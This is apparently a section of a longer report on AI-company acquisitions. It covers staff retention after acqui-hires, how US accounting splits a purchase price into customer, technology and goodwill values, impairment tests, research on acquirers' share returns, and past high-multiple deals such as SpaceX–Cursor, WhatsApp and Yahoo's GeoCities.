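The Census records do not show whether someone resigned or lost their job. Kim found that acquired staff who left were no more likely than other leavers to become unemployed. Departures were also no higher at startups that owned patents, where more people would have left if buyers had wanted the technology and dismissed the staff. Neither check rules out dismissals completely.

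Buyers got better at keeping staff as they made more acquisitions. The departure rate after a mismatched purchase averaged about 60%, but it was 0.9 percentage points lower for each startup the buyer had bought before. Experienced buyers were no better at avoiding mismatched startups.

Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, reached a similar result from different data. They linked more than 30 million résumés to two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies and compared acquired staff with similar people the same buyer hired that year. Acquired staff left at a much higher rate. The gap was wider for senior people and those with advanced degrees, and departures were highest in critical executive, technical, business development and sales jobs. This matters a lot for AI deals because their buyers pay mostly for senior technical staff.

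Some of the people who leave become competitors. Kim (2020), in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, found that being acquired made staff considerably more likely to start their own companies. One likely reason is that a new owner may not prioritize their ideas.

How the buyer treats the team also affects how many stay. Kim (2024), in *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, found a smaller gap in retention between acquired staff and recruits when the founders stayed with the team, people had worked at the startup for longer, and the buyer kept it as a separate unit. *Acqui-hires*, a 2023 study by Boyacıoğlu, Özdemir and Karim, found that founders were more likely to leave early when the buyer absorbed the team in a way that did not suit the team's kind of knowledge.

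These results favour Nvidia's plan for Hugging Face, which will remain a separate unit under its own chief executive. They are less encouraging for Poolside, whose engineers will join Nvidia without their founders. But Poolside's engineers receive individual job offers and can refuse them, as Kim's ordinary recruits could, so licence-and-hire deals may lose fewer people than full acquisitions. Nobody has yet tested this on a large sample, and Kim's data end in 2011, long before AI companies began competing for researchers at today's prices.

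The difference in departure rates has a large effect on what Nvidia is paying for each engineer who stays. If all 109 Poolside engineers join Nvidia and then leave at the same rate as ordinary recruits, 96 will remain after a year, at a cost of about $63 million each. If they leave at the rate of acquired staff, 72 will remain, at about $83 million each.

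## How the buyer's accounts divide the price

A company that buys another has to publish a breakdown of the price. US accounting rules require the buyer to value each asset it can identify, such as customer relationships and software, and to record the rest of the price as goodwill. The breakdown doesn't fully show how much a buyer paid for users, technology and staff, because most of the price of a fast-growing company ends up as goodwill, which can reflect synergy, talented staff or a mistake.

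### The steps under US rules

The rules come from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets US accounting standards. They apply when a buyer gains control of a business.

1. The buyer fixes the acquisition date, the day it takes control.
2. It adds up what it paid, counting its own shares at their market price on that date and any earn-out at its estimated value.
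3. It lists the target's assets and debts and values each at what an ordinary market buyer would pay.
4. It allows for future tax on assets whose value it has raised.
5. It records whatever remains of the price as goodwill.

The buyer has up to a year to correct its first estimates.

The price in the buyer's accounts is often lower than the announced price because accounting rules treat awards that staff have yet to earn as future wages. Suppose an engineer has served one year of a four-year award worth $4 million when the sale closes, and the buyer replaces it with an equal award of its own shares. The buyer records $1 million of the award as part of the price and the other $3 million as an expense over the next three years. For the same reason, Nvidia's accounts will probably show a price for Hugging Face closer to $11.9 billion than to $12.93 billion.

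The buyer lists an asset separately if it rests on a contract or legal right, or if the owner could sell or license it on its own. Patents, software, trademarks and customer contracts qualify. Data sometimes does. Reddit licenses its archive, so a buyer of Reddit could list it. Records of customers' work are harder to list if confidentiality terms forbid the company to sell them.

### Valuing customers and technology

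Suppose a buyer pays $1 billion for a startup with $50 million of annual revenue, $50 million in cash and no debt.

Valuers usually price customer relationships with the excess earnings method, which forecasts revenue only from customers the startup already has. If those customers bring in $50 million this year and a fifth of that revenue disappears each year, $40 million remains next year and $32 million the year after. Assume 30% of revenue is left after running costs and tax. Serving those customers also takes software, a brand and staff, so the valuer deducts a notional rent for each, here 15% of revenue in total. That leaves 15% of revenue, which is $6 million next year and shrinks by 20% a year. At a 12% discount rate, the customers are worth 6/(0.12 + 0.20) = $18.75 million.

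Buyers commonly value technology by relief from royalty, which estimates what the company would pay to license its software if someone else owned it. Suppose products based on the present software will bring in $80 million, $100 million and $60 million over three years before new software replaces it. A 20% royalty would cost 15% of revenue after tax, or $12 million, $15 million and $9 million. Discounted at 12%, these payments are worth $29 million. The same calculation with a 2% royalty values the brand at $2.9 million.

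| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Cash | $50 million |
| Customer relationships | $19 million |
| Technology | $29 million |
| Brand | $3 million |
| Future tax on the three assets above, at 25% | −$13 million |
| Goodwill | $912 million |
| Price | $1,000 million |

Goodwill is 91% of the price, although the startup has good customers and useful software. The methods leave out customers it has yet to win and software it has yet to write, which are the main reasons to pay 20 times revenue. They also leave out synergy that only this buyer could obtain, because the valuer has to assume an ordinary market buyer. If Nvidia expects Hugging Face to raise its chip sales, anything it pays for those extra sales will be part of goodwill.

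A higher price hardly changes the other lines. If rival bidders pushed the price to $1.5 billion, the extra $500 million would all go to goodwill, raising its share of the price to 94%. At a price of $250 million, or 5 times revenue, the share would be 65%. The goodwill share therefore rises almost automatically with the revenue multiple.

Buyers also have some freedom in choosing the inputs, and a reason to favour goodwill. A listed US company spreads the cost of customer relationships and software over their expected lives, which lowers its reported profit each year, but it does not do this with goodwill. Moving $300 million from software with a three-year life to goodwill therefore raises pre-tax profit by $100 million a year for three years. Ron Shalev, Ivy Zhang and Yong Zhang found in *CEO Compensation and Fair Value Accounting* (2013) that chief executives whose pay depended more on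 profit-based bonuses tended to assign more of the price to goodwill.

### Why staff fall into goodwill

Accountants call the employees who come with a business its assembled workforce. FASB does not let the buyer of a business list them as an asset, because the buyer cannot sell them separately and they can usually resign. The buyer can separately list a contract that stops a founder from competing, but not the founder's skill.

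Valuers estimate the workforce's value anyway, because they need it for the notional rent in the customer calculation. They normally value the workforce at the cost of replacing everyone. If recruiting and training an engineer costs $150,000, a team of 100 is worth $15 million by this method. The estimate stays in the valuer's working papers, and the buyer's accounts include the amount in goodwill. The $150,000 is far below the $55 million per engineer that Nvidia agreed to pay in the Poolside deal, because replacement cost ignores what a rare team might achieve.

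As an exception to this rule, a buyer that acquires a group of assets too limited to count as a business can list the workforce separately. Two buyers could therefore pay the same amount for similar teams but report the workforce differently, depending on whether software and other operations came with the people.

### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

The largest recent example of these rules is SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. SpaceX had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, and xAI's Grok models lagged behind their rivals, especially at writing code, according to Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*.

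SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two agreements that SpaceX and Cursor signed in April. Under the first, SpaceX supplied computing capacity and the companies worked together on AI models. The second gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. If SpaceX dropped the option, it would owe Cursor $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services under the computing agreement. By June, therefore, buying Cursor cost only $50 billion more than dropping the option. PitchBook (2026) described the $10 billion as a hedge.

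SpaceX listed its shares in June and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). It exercised the option days later, on 16 June, according to *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) from Kirkland & Ellis, Cursor's lawyers.

PitchBook calculated in April that the price was 30 times Cursor's run-rate revenue of $2 billion. By signing, Cursor's run rate from business customers alone was about $2.6 billion, according to a Reuters report cited by Nordqvist (2026) in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. That lowers the multiple to 23, or about 22 after subtracting Cursor's $2.7 billion of cash from the price. Including individual subscribers' payments would lower it further.

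The agreement fixed the price in dollars and left the number of shares open until closing. SpaceX would divide the $60 billion by its average share price over the seven trading days before the deal closed. When the companies signed, the shares were more than 56% above their $135 offer price, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). At about $211 a share, $60 billion would have equaled about 285 million shares, including those for staff awards.

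SpaceX's share price had fallen sharply by the time the purchase closed on 14 August. Nordqvist reports that SpaceX allocated 391 million shares, about 3% of its total, to Cursor's shareholders and to staff whose awards had vested. It also took over 29.1 million unvested share awards and 44.4 million options, which employees still have to earn or pay for.

The accounting value of the shares is below $60 billion, because that figure also covers the unvested awards and the options. If Nordqvist's counts of awards and options are in SpaceX shares, the 391 million shares were worth between $51 billion and $56 billion at the seven-day average price. Counting every option as a full share gives the lower figure, and ignoring options gives the higher one. The accounts use the price on the closing day instead of the average, and add the part of the staff awards earned before the sale. Morningstar's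 *SpaceX* put the fair value of a SpaceX share at $62, which would make the 391 million shares worth $24 billion.

SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to September contains the first accounts to include Cursor, but the division of the price was not available. Cursor's balance sheet gives a rough idea of the split. At the end of January, the company had $3.1 billion in assets and about $550 million in liabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Its net assets of $2.55 billion were about 4% of the $60 billion price, so nearly all of the price must be assigned to customers, technology, brand or goodwill. Nordqvist reports that SpaceX expected most of it to be goodwill.

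Outsiders have little information to check the values SpaceX assigns. Tunguz notes that neither the registration statement nor the June filing gave any figure for Cursor's users, seats or customers. SpaceX issued the shares through a private placement, so it did not have to publish the longer document that usually accompanies a large share deal. PitchBook counted more than 1 million daily Cursor users in April, which puts the price at up to $60,000 per daily user. That is far above the $718 per user for Hugging Face, but Cursor's revenue per user was also higher, at up to $2,000 a year against about $8 at Hugging Face.

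SpaceX said it expected Cursor's records of programmers' prompts, corrections and design decisions to improve SpaceX's models. A valuer could include some of the records' value in technology if Cursor's contracts allow the records to be used for training. But most of the benefit would come through Grok, so it would count as a synergy and be recorded as goodwill. If SpaceX bought Cursor mainly for its data, the accounts would therefore not show it.

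### WhatsApp, LinkedIn and GitHub

Facebook and Microsoft have published full breakdowns of the price for three earlier purchases of companies with large user bases. The table uses Facebook's annual report for 2014 and Microsoft's annual reports for the years ending June 2017 and June 2019. Each percentage is a share of the accounting price, and the rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

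| Company and buyer | Price in the accounts | Users or customers | Technology | Brand | Goodwill | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, Facebook | $17.2 billion | 11.8% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 89.1% | −5.1% |
| LinkedIn, Microsoft | $27.0 billion | 13.4% | 7.8% | 8.0% | 62.2% | 8.7% |
| GitHub, Microsoft | $6.9 billion | 9.4% | 6.5% | 2.5% | 79.4% | 2.3% |

"Everything else" is negative for WhatsApp because it had few ordinary assets and Facebook had to allow for future tax on the users, technology and brand. LinkedIn had over $3 billion in cash and investments, which partly explains its smaller goodwill share. It also had by far the most revenue of the three, so its customers, software and brand could be valued more highly under the usual methods.

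Users and customers make up between 9% and 13% of the price in all three deals. Facebook paid about $42 for each WhatsApp user at the announced price but recorded them in its accounts at about $4.50 each. Microsoft paid $268 per GitHub developer, while the customer line in its accounts comes to $23 per developer. The excess earnings method, like customer lifetime value, leaves out network effects, so the value of those effects ends up in goodwill. The low figures therefore don't show that the users were unimportant.

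The expected lives of the assets are a little more informative about scarcity. Microsoft expected LinkedIn's technology to last three years and its customer relationships seven, and GitHub's to last five and eight. Microsoft evidently thought rivals could catch up with the software well before the customers left. But these are the buyer's estimates, made at purchase, and a longer life also reduces the yearly charge against profit.

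Buyers have to explain in a note why they recorded goodwill. Microsoft attributed most of it to synergies in both deals, and Facebook also mentioned future growth and its position in mobile services. Such explanations could apply to almost any purchase, and buyers have no incentive to say they paid too much.

Goodwill can include overpayment. In *Is Goodwill an Asset?* (1998), L. Todd Johnson and Kimberley Petrone, who worked at FASB, divided goodwill into six components. Two make up what they called core goodwill, which is the extra value of a business that already runs as a whole and the synergy from combining it with the buyer's. Two more come from unrecorded assets and from assets recorded below their true value. The last two are overvaluation of whatever the buyer paid with, such as its shares, and plain overpayment. A buyer cannot book an overpayment as an immediate loss, because nobody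 can measure it reliably on the day of the sale.

Goodwill therefore doesn't distinguish a scarcity premium from the winner's curse. Suppose a startup is worth $2 billion alone, including $400 million of identifiable assets, and would bring its buyer $5 billion of synergy. If the buyer pays $7 billion because a rival bid nearly as much, goodwill is $6.6 billion and the buyer breaks even. If the synergy is really worth only $1 billion, the buyer has lost $4 billion, but goodwill is still $6.6 billion. Without a rival, the buyer might have paid $3 billion, and goodwill would have been $2.6 billion for the same company.

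### Impairment

A write-down, called an impairment, is supposed to show when goodwill has lost value. At least once a year, a US company compares the fair value of each reporting unit (a division or a business within one) with the unit's value in the accounts. It can skip this calculation if it judges a shortfall unlikely. If a unit stands at $10 billion in the accounts but is worth only $6 billion, the company reduces its goodwill by $4 billion and reports a loss of that size.

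The impairment test covers the whole unit, so it can miss a failed purchase if the rest of the unit is successful. Facebook treated its entire business as one segment when it bought WhatsApp. At the end of 2014 its shares were worth about $218 billion, against $36 billion of net assets in its accounts. If WhatsApp had become worthless the next day, Facebook would still have been worth about $200 billion, and the test would have shown no impairment.

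A failed acquisition shows up in the accounts more readily when the buyer puts it in a weak unit. Microsoft bought the advertising company aQuantive for about $6.3 billion in 2007 and put it in its loss-making online division. Even so, it took until 2012 to write off $6.2 billion of that division's goodwill, mostly from aQuantive. Companies can also reorganise their units, which moves goodwill from one to another and makes an old purchase harder to trace.

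Managers estimate the fair values, and often avoid writing down goodwill even when the share price suggests a write-down is due. *Evidence on the Use of Unverifiable Estimates in Required Goodwill Impairment* (2012), by Karthik Ramanna and Ross Watts, examines companies whose market value had been below the book value of their net assets for two years running. About seven in ten wrote down no goodwill. In some cases the goodwill may have been sound, but the pattern partly matched managers' incentives.

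Cursor may already have suffered the kind of setback the test is meant to detect. In September 2026, OpenAI ended its partnership with Cursor because it did not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service, according to the job site Simplify's summary of a Wired report. Cursor was one of OpenAI's five largest customers, and OpenAI had expected more than $1 billion a year from it. Programmers who want OpenAI's models now have a reason to use another tool. The change of owner itself damaged the business, as it did at Scale after Meta's investment.

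SpaceX is still unlikely to take a write-down soon if it tests its AI segment as a single unit. The segment's revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). At its June run rate, Cursor would have brought in about $340 million in revenue between closing and the end of September, less than 5% of the segment's third-quarter total. Anthropic's contract to rent computing from SpaceX is worth $3.75 billion a quarter at its full rate.

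The way SpaceX recorded xAI and the social network X probably gives the segment a further cushion. Musk controlled all three companies, so their mergers were combinations under common control, in which US rules require the buyer to record assets at their old accounting values and add no new goodwill. If xAI is worth much more than its accounts show, that excess would have to disappear before the test showed any loss on Cursor.

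A write-down is also weak evidence that the original price was too high, because higher interest rates or a fall in technology shares can cause a write-down years after a sensible purchase. For a small business inside a large buyer, the acquired business's sales and customer numbers are a better guide, if the buyer still publishes them.

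## What large studies show about buyers' returns

Researchers have used buyers' share prices to judge tens of thousands of acquisitions since 1980. Share prices depend on what outside investors think, whereas a buyer's accounts depend on its managers' estimates. Purchases of private companies have usually raised the buyer's value slightly, while some large purchases, mostly by companies that investors already valued very highly, have lowered it by billions of dollars. It is hard to say how much of these changes the acquisitions caused, because nobody can observe how the same buyer would have done without the deal.

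### Returns around the announcement

The most common measure of a buyer's return is the abnormal return over a few days around the announcement. Suppose a company worth $50 billion announces that it will buy a startup for $5 billion, and over three days its shares fall 2% while the market rises 0.5%.

1. The abnormal return is −2% − 0.5% = −2.5%.
2. On a value of $50 billion, that is a loss of $1.25 billion.
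3. The buyer's shareholders have lost 25 cents for every dollar the company is spending.

Some researchers first estimate how strongly the share usually follows the market. If this share normally moves 1.4% when the market moves 1%, investors would have expected a rise of 0.7%, and the abnormal return is −2.7%.

The company did not necessarily overpay by $1.25 billion, because investors also learn about the buyer from the announcement, for example that its own product is struggling or that its managers think its shares are overpriced. Investors may also have expected the deal. If they already thought a deal worth $1 billion to the buyer was 70% likely, the announcement adds only $300 million to the buyer's market value. NBER's *Evidence on the Long-Run Effects of Mergers* also notes that trading around a merger can push prices away from their true level, and that investors can be wrong.

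### Returns over several years, and operating profit

Measuring returns over a longer period allows time for investors to correct their mistakes. The buy-and-hold abnormal return is the buyer's total return over, say, three years, minus the return on a benchmark. If $100 invested in the buyer grows to $120 while $100 invested in the benchmark grows to $135, the abnormal return is −15 percentage points.

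Over three years, though, many things besides the acquisition affect a buyer's returns. The benchmark may also be a poor estimate of how the buyer would have done without the deal. Suppose an overvalued company's shares would have fallen 30% in a flat market without the deal, but fall only 20% because it used some of them to buy a sound business. The purchase helped, but the long-run measure shows a 20% loss.

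Other researchers look at operating profit as a percentage of assets, which doesn't depend on investors' moods. This measure suits mature companies better than startups. A buyer with $10 billion of assets and $1.2 billion of operating profit earns 12%. If it issues $1 billion of new shares to buy a startup that breaks even, the figure drops to 10.9%, even if the startup's later growth will justify the price.

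### Highly valued buyers and the losses of 1998 to 2001

*Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, 2003) covers 12,023 acquisitions by listed US companies from 1980 to 2001, each worth at least 1% of the market value of the buyer's assets. From 1998 to 2001, around the peak of the dot-com boom, buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion in the three days around announcements, or 12 cents for every dollar spent on acquisitions.

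The average abnormal return in those four years was still positive, at 0.69%. The average counts every buyer equally, whatever its size. If nine buyers worth $1 billion each gain 2% and one worth $100 billion loses 5%, the average return is +1.3%, but shareholders as a group lose $4.8 billion.

Of 4,136 acquisitions made between 1998 and 2001, 87 cost the buyers' shareholders more than $1 billion each, for a total of $397 billion. Buyers' shareholders gained a total of $157 billion from the other deals. The 87 deals made up 2.1% of the acquisitions but 43% of the money spent.

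Overpayment alone can't explain all of these losses, because a buyer that gets nothing for its money loses only $1 per dollar spent. The median loss on the 87 deals was $0.73 per dollar spent, but the average of the 87 ratios was $2.31, so some buyers lost far more than they paid. Moeller and colleagues also found little evidence that these buyers paid larger premiums than others. They concluded that in most cases the announcement led investors to doubt the buyer's own very high valuation.

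The buyers' later results support this. The same companies had gained $20 billion from announcing other acquisitions in the two years before their big losses, and they lost $110 billion in the two years afterwards. An investor who bought each company's shares after its announcement and held them until the end of 2002 would have lost about 53%, compared with 14% for companies of similar size in the same industries.

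Highly valued buyers had also done badly before the dot-com boom. *Glamour, Value and the Postacquisition Performance of Acquiring Firms* (Rau and Vermaelen, 1998) covers more than 3,100 mergers and nearly 350 tender offers (offers made directly to the target's shareholders) from 1980 to 1991. According to Purdue News (1998), highly valued buyers in mergers did about 17% worse over the next three years than companies of similar size and valuation. Buyers with low valuations did 8 to 16% better than their peers. Rau and Vermaelen think managers and investors expected the highly valued companies' past success to continue.

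The same figures would appear if managers of overvalued companies knowingly used their shares to buy other companies before the price fell, and the purchase could then have made the fall smaller. Savor and Lu (2009), in *Do Stock Mergers Create Value for Acquirers?*, compared buyers with companies whose acquisition attempts had failed, and found support for the idea that overvalued buyers benefit their long-term shareholders by paying in shares.

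### Private targets

Most AI startups are private, and buyers have generally earned higher returns from acquiring private companies than listed ones. *What Do Returns to Acquiring Firms Tell Us?* (Fuller, Netter and Stegemoller, 2002) covers 3,135 acquisitions from 1990 to 2000 by 539 listed US companies that each bought at least five companies within three years. Because the same buyers bought different kinds of company, differences in returns probably reflect the targets more than the buyers.

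| Target | Number of deals | Buyer's average abnormal return over five days |
|---|---|---|
| Listed company | 456 | −1.00% |
| Private company | 2,060 | +2.08% |
| Subsidiary of a listed company | 619 | +2.75% |

The loss on listed companies came mainly from deals paid for in shares, where the buyer's return was −1.86%. Buyers of private companies gained whether they paid in shares (2.43%) or cash (1.62%).

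Fuller and colleagues suggest that buyers get private companies at a discount because the owners can't easily sell their shares to anyone else. Owners who take the buyer's shares instead of cash can also postpone their tax bill, and may accept a lower price in return. The owners of a sought-after AI startup have less reason to accept a discount. OpenRouter's owners, for example, had fresh cash and several interested buyers.

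Buyers' gains also shrank as they made more acquisitions. For private targets, the buyer's return was 3.22% on the first purchase and 0.72% on the fifth and later ones. Investors probably expected the later deals, but Fuller and colleagues also think that companies that buy in quick succession may negotiate less well. Apple, Meta and Microsoft, the most frequent buyers in Ansari's count of AI acquisitions, have each made far more than five purchases.

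NBER's *Big Firms Lose Value in Acquisitions* summarises another study by Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, which covers about twenty years. The study found that buyers of private companies gained on average but lost money in total, because of a few very large losses in the late 1990s.

### Deals after 2009

Buyers of listed companies have since done better. *Value creation from M&As* (Alexandridis, Antypas and Travlos, 2017) covers 26,078 US deals from 1990 to 2015. Buyers' average abnormal return on listed companies rose from −1.08% before 2010 to +1.05% from 2010 onwards. The share of these deals that raised the buyer's value rose from 39% in the previous decade to 54%. Deals of at least $500 million improved most, with an average return of 2.54%. Returns on private targets stayed positive but did not improve on average.

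Alexandridis and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in buyers' returns to the 2008 financial crisis, after which boards became more independent and managers less overconfident. If they are right, there is less reason to expect the same improvement at companies controlled by one person, such as Elon Musk's SpaceX. The mix of buyers may also have changed, since companies that lost heavily on acquisitions before the crisis were less likely to make more afterwards.

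The study measures only investors' first reaction. Share prices rose in most years from 2010 to 2015, and investors who were optimistic about buyers could have been too optimistic about those buyers' acquisitions.

### Winners and losers of bidding contests

None of these studies directly tests whether competition for a scarce company makes the winner pay too much. *Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2012, revised 2016) comes closest. It uses the losing bidder to estimate how the winner would have fared without the deal. Both companies wanted the same target at the same time, so they probably had similar plans and prospects.

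The study works in three steps.

1. Malmendier and colleagues found 112 contests between 1985 and 2012 in which at least two listed companies had open bids for the same target, and one of them completed the purchase.
2. They kept the half that lasted longest, which took at least six months and about 13 on average. When one bidder values the target far more than the other, the weaker one soon gives up. A long contest suggests that both would pay about the same, so either could have won.
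3. They compared the winner's shares with the loser's for three years before the contest and three years after it.

The first three years serve as a check on the method. In the 56 long contests, the winner's and loser's shares usually moved closely together before the first bid, as did analysts' forecasts of their earnings. This link was less than half as strong in short contests, which supports the choice of long ones.

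After the contest, the winners' shares fell behind the losers', and three years after completion they had done 24% worse. About a third of that gap had opened by the time the purchase closed, and the rest built up gradually.

Malmendier and colleagues then split the contests in several ways. The last column of the table gives the p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true gap were zero.

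| Contests | Winners' return relative to losers' | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 long contests | −24% | 0.03 |
| The 43 that newspapers confirmed as contests | −35% | 0.01 |
| Two bidders | −25% | 0.05 |
| More than two bidders | −19% | 0.29 |
| Listed target | −34% | 0.00 |
| Private target | +15% | 0.59 |
| Winner paid entirely in cash | −56% | 0.01 |
| Winner paid at least partly in shares | −20% | 0.08 |
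| Before 2000 | −55% | 0.00 |
| After 2000 | +14% | 0.38 |

If winners had paid only what the target was worth to them, they should have kept pace with the losers, so the overall gap is evidence of overpayment. It also matches Richard Roll's prediction that winners of contests do worse than losers. The usual measures would not have shown this, because the winners' average abnormal return at the announcement was −1.1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and over three years they did as well as the market. Their underperformance appears only in comparison with the losers, who beat the market.

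But overpaying for the target probably explains less than half of the 24% gap. The average premium in these contests was 63% of the target's market value but only 10% of the buyer's, so a winner that got nothing for its premium would have lost about 10% of its value. Operating cash flow stayed similar for winners and losers, but the winners' net debt rose from 12% to 20% of their value, while the losers' barely changed. Malmendier and colleagues suspect that this borrowing held the winners back.

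The number of bidders made no clear difference either, although the winner's curse should be worse with more rivals. Audra Boone and Harold Mulherin had found the same in 2008 for the private stage of bidding, before any offer becomes public. AI startups are mostly sold at that stage, so the 2008 result may be more relevant to them. Most contests had few bidders, so neither study can rule out a modest effect.

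Malmendier and colleagues compared winning bidders with equally valued rivals and found that high valuations did not hurt the winners. This casts doubt on Rau and Vermaelen's interpretation of their results. Highly valued buyers may earn poor returns because their shares were already overpriced, whether or not they win the target.

### Doubts about the contest study

The main objection to the method is that the acquisition could also have affected the losing bidder. If a merged company raises its prices, for example, competitors can raise theirs without having paid for an acquisition. Malmendier and colleagues reply that companies would not fight for months to win a deal that helps the loser more. This reply assumes that the bidders judged their own interests correctly, which the results call into question.

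If the asset is truly scarce, the bias could go in the opposite direction. If the winner uses the target to take the loser's customers, the loser's shares fall, and the winner looks good in comparison even if it overpaid. The loser's returns are then a poor guide to how the winner would have done if no one had bought the target, but a good guide to how it would have done if a rival had, which was the alternative the winner faced.

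The sample is small and its results vary widely. Winners did worse than losers in two-thirds of the 56 contests, but a quarter of the winners beat their rivals by more than 13% and another quarter trailed by more than 68%. The improvement after 2000 is the most relevant finding for recent deals. Hostile bids, which did especially badly, had become much rarer by then, and the improvement is consistent with the better returns Alexandridis and colleagues found after 2009.

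### How far the results apply to AI deals

These samples all end by 2015, before the recent AI deals. The best-known of those deals would not have met the usual conditions for inclusion anyway.

| Deal | Why the usual samples would leave it out |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | The price is less than 1% of Nvidia's value |
| Stripe and OpenRouter | Stripe has no listed shares |
| SpaceX and Cursor | SpaceX's shares had traded for only days, and investors had known the price since April |
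| Meta and Scale | Meta bought 49%, without control |
| Google and Windsurf, Nvidia and Groq | The buyer licensed technology and hired staff instead of buying the company |

The 1% condition excludes purchases whose effects would be hard to distinguish from ordinary share price movements. Suppose a company is worth $4 trillion and its shares typically move 2% a day, or about 3.5% over three days. Ordinary movements would change its value by about $140 billion over that period, which would hide the effect of a $13 billion purchase. Even if every such purchase were a complete waste of money, a researcher would need about 450 of them to show a loss reliably.

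Average percentage gains don't apply to the largest buyers. The 2.08% gain on private targets would be worth $83 billion to a $4 trillion company, far more than it could plausibly make from a $13 billion purchase. That average comes from much smaller companies. In Fuller and colleagues' sample, the median buyer of a private company was worth $440 million and the median private target cost $18 million.

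That is close to the size of most AI acquisitions. The median deal in Ansari's sample was $23 million. Many such startups probably had few other offers, so their buyers may well have got the discount that Fuller and colleagues describe. The discount is least likely when several rich companies want the same startup, and those deals also have the highest multiples.

The contest study is closer to those cases in one way, because more than one company wanted each target. But its clearest losses came from listed targets and from cash purchases, and winners tended to borrow heavily. Stripe and SpaceX bought private companies mostly or entirely with shares, and Nvidia could pay for Hugging Face from less than two weeks of revenue. For private targets, the study's estimate slightly favours winners but is far too uncertain to rely on.

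Buyers' losses from 1998 to 2001 are a better warning for a company like SpaceX, which paid for Cursor with shares that Morningstar valued at less than half their market price. The buyers that lost most in those years were also highly valued and often paid in shares. In some cases their shareholders lost more than the price of the acquisition, probably because investors had decided that the buyer itself was worth less.

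## What became of companies bought at high multiples

Most acquisition studies follow a company for no more than three years after the purchase, which is too soon to judge a platform bought for its potential. Buyers have owned a few large platforms for a decade or more, long enough to compare the price with what they eventually got.

### Choosing the cases

Famous acquisitions tend to be triumphs or disasters, so it is safer to choose cases by a rule that ignores results. The cases below are well-known purchases in which the company had at least a million users, the buyer agreed to pay $1 billion or more, and the price was more than 6 times the previous year's revenue. Only a quarter of the private software companies in Ansari's data sold for more than 6 times revenue.

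The rule does not fully remove hindsight, because some deals are well known only for how they turned out. Other deals would also qualify under it. At Home, an internet provider, agreed in 1999 to buy the web portal Excite for $6.7 billion and went bankrupt in 2001. Microsoft bought Skype for $8.5 billion in 2011 and closed it in 2025. Salesforce bought Slack, a workplace messaging service, for $27.7 billion in 2021 and still runs it.

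The table uses prices at announcement. Revenue is for the last full year before the deal, except for GitHub, where it is an annualised estimate. The revenue figures for Tumblr and GitHub come from press reports.

| Company, buyer and year | Price | Revenue | Multiple | Users at the time | Later measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCities, Yahoo, 1999 | $4.6 billion | $18.4 million | 250 | 3.5 million member sites | Closed in 2009, except in Japan |
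| Broadcast.com, Yahoo, 1999 | $5.7 billion | $21.8 million | 262 | 0.8 million visitors a day | Closed within a few years |
| YouTube, Google, 2006 | $1.65 billion | Never published | Unknown | About 70 million visitors a month | Revenue above $60 billion in 2025 |
| Instagram, Facebook, 2012 | $1 billion | None | None | 30 million accounts | Revenue of $32.4 billion in 2021 |
| Tumblr, Yahoo, 2013 | $1.1 billion | $13 million | 85 | 300 million visitors a month | Sold in 2019, reportedly for under $3 million |
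| WhatsApp, Facebook, 2014 | $19 billion | $10.2 million | 1,860 | 450 million a month | Revenue of about $2 billion a year in 2025 |
| LinkedIn, Microsoft, 2016 | $26.2 billion | $3.0 billion | 8.8 | 433 million members | Revenue of $17.8 billion in the year to June 2025 |
| GitHub, Microsoft, 2018 | $7.5 billion | $200–300 million | 25–38 | 28 million developers | Annualised revenue of $2 billion in 2024 |

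### Yahoo's three purchases

Within three months in 1999, Yahoo, which ran one of the most popular web portals of the decade, agreed to buy GeoCities, which hosted home pages that members built themselves, and Broadcast.com, which streamed radio and video. It paid for both in shares. Newspapers usually put the GeoCities price at about $3.6 billion, but that excludes staff options, of which there were 8.9 million according to Internet News' *Yahoo! to Acquire GeoCities* (1999). Including them brings the price to $4.6 billion. The $5.7 billion price for Broadcast.com also includes options, worth about $0.9 billion according to CBS News' *Yahoo! To Buy Broadcast.com*.

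In the merger document that GeoCities (1999) sent its shareholders, its adviser Goldman Sachs calculated that Yahoo was paying 154.8 times GeoCities' latest quarterly revenue scaled up to a year. The median for similar listed companies was 24.1 times forecast 1999 revenue, but Yahoo's own shares traded at 118 times forecast revenue. On Goldman's forecasts, GeoCities would bring in 11.8% of the combined company's 1999 revenue, and its owners would receive 10.0% of the combined shares. That exchange looks fair, but it would look equally fair if both companies were wildly overpriced. Goldman stood to earn about $23 million if the merger closed and nothing for its fairness opinion alone.

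Chip Morris, a fund manager at T. Rowe Price, told CNNfn (*Yahoo! buying*, 1999) that Yahoo was paying a "ridiculous price" for Broadcast.com with extremely overvalued shares, and called such mergers "wampum for wampum deals".

By September 2001 Yahoo's shares had fallen to about $8, roughly 90% below their split-adjusted level at the GeoCities announcement. Yahoo had agreed to issue about 27.4 million shares and options for GeoCities and 34 million for Broadcast.com. The split doubled those numbers, so at $8 each they would have been worth about $440 million and $540 million. Yahoo's shareholders had given up about a fifth of their company and got almost nothing for it, though this cost them much less than paying $10 billion in cash would have.

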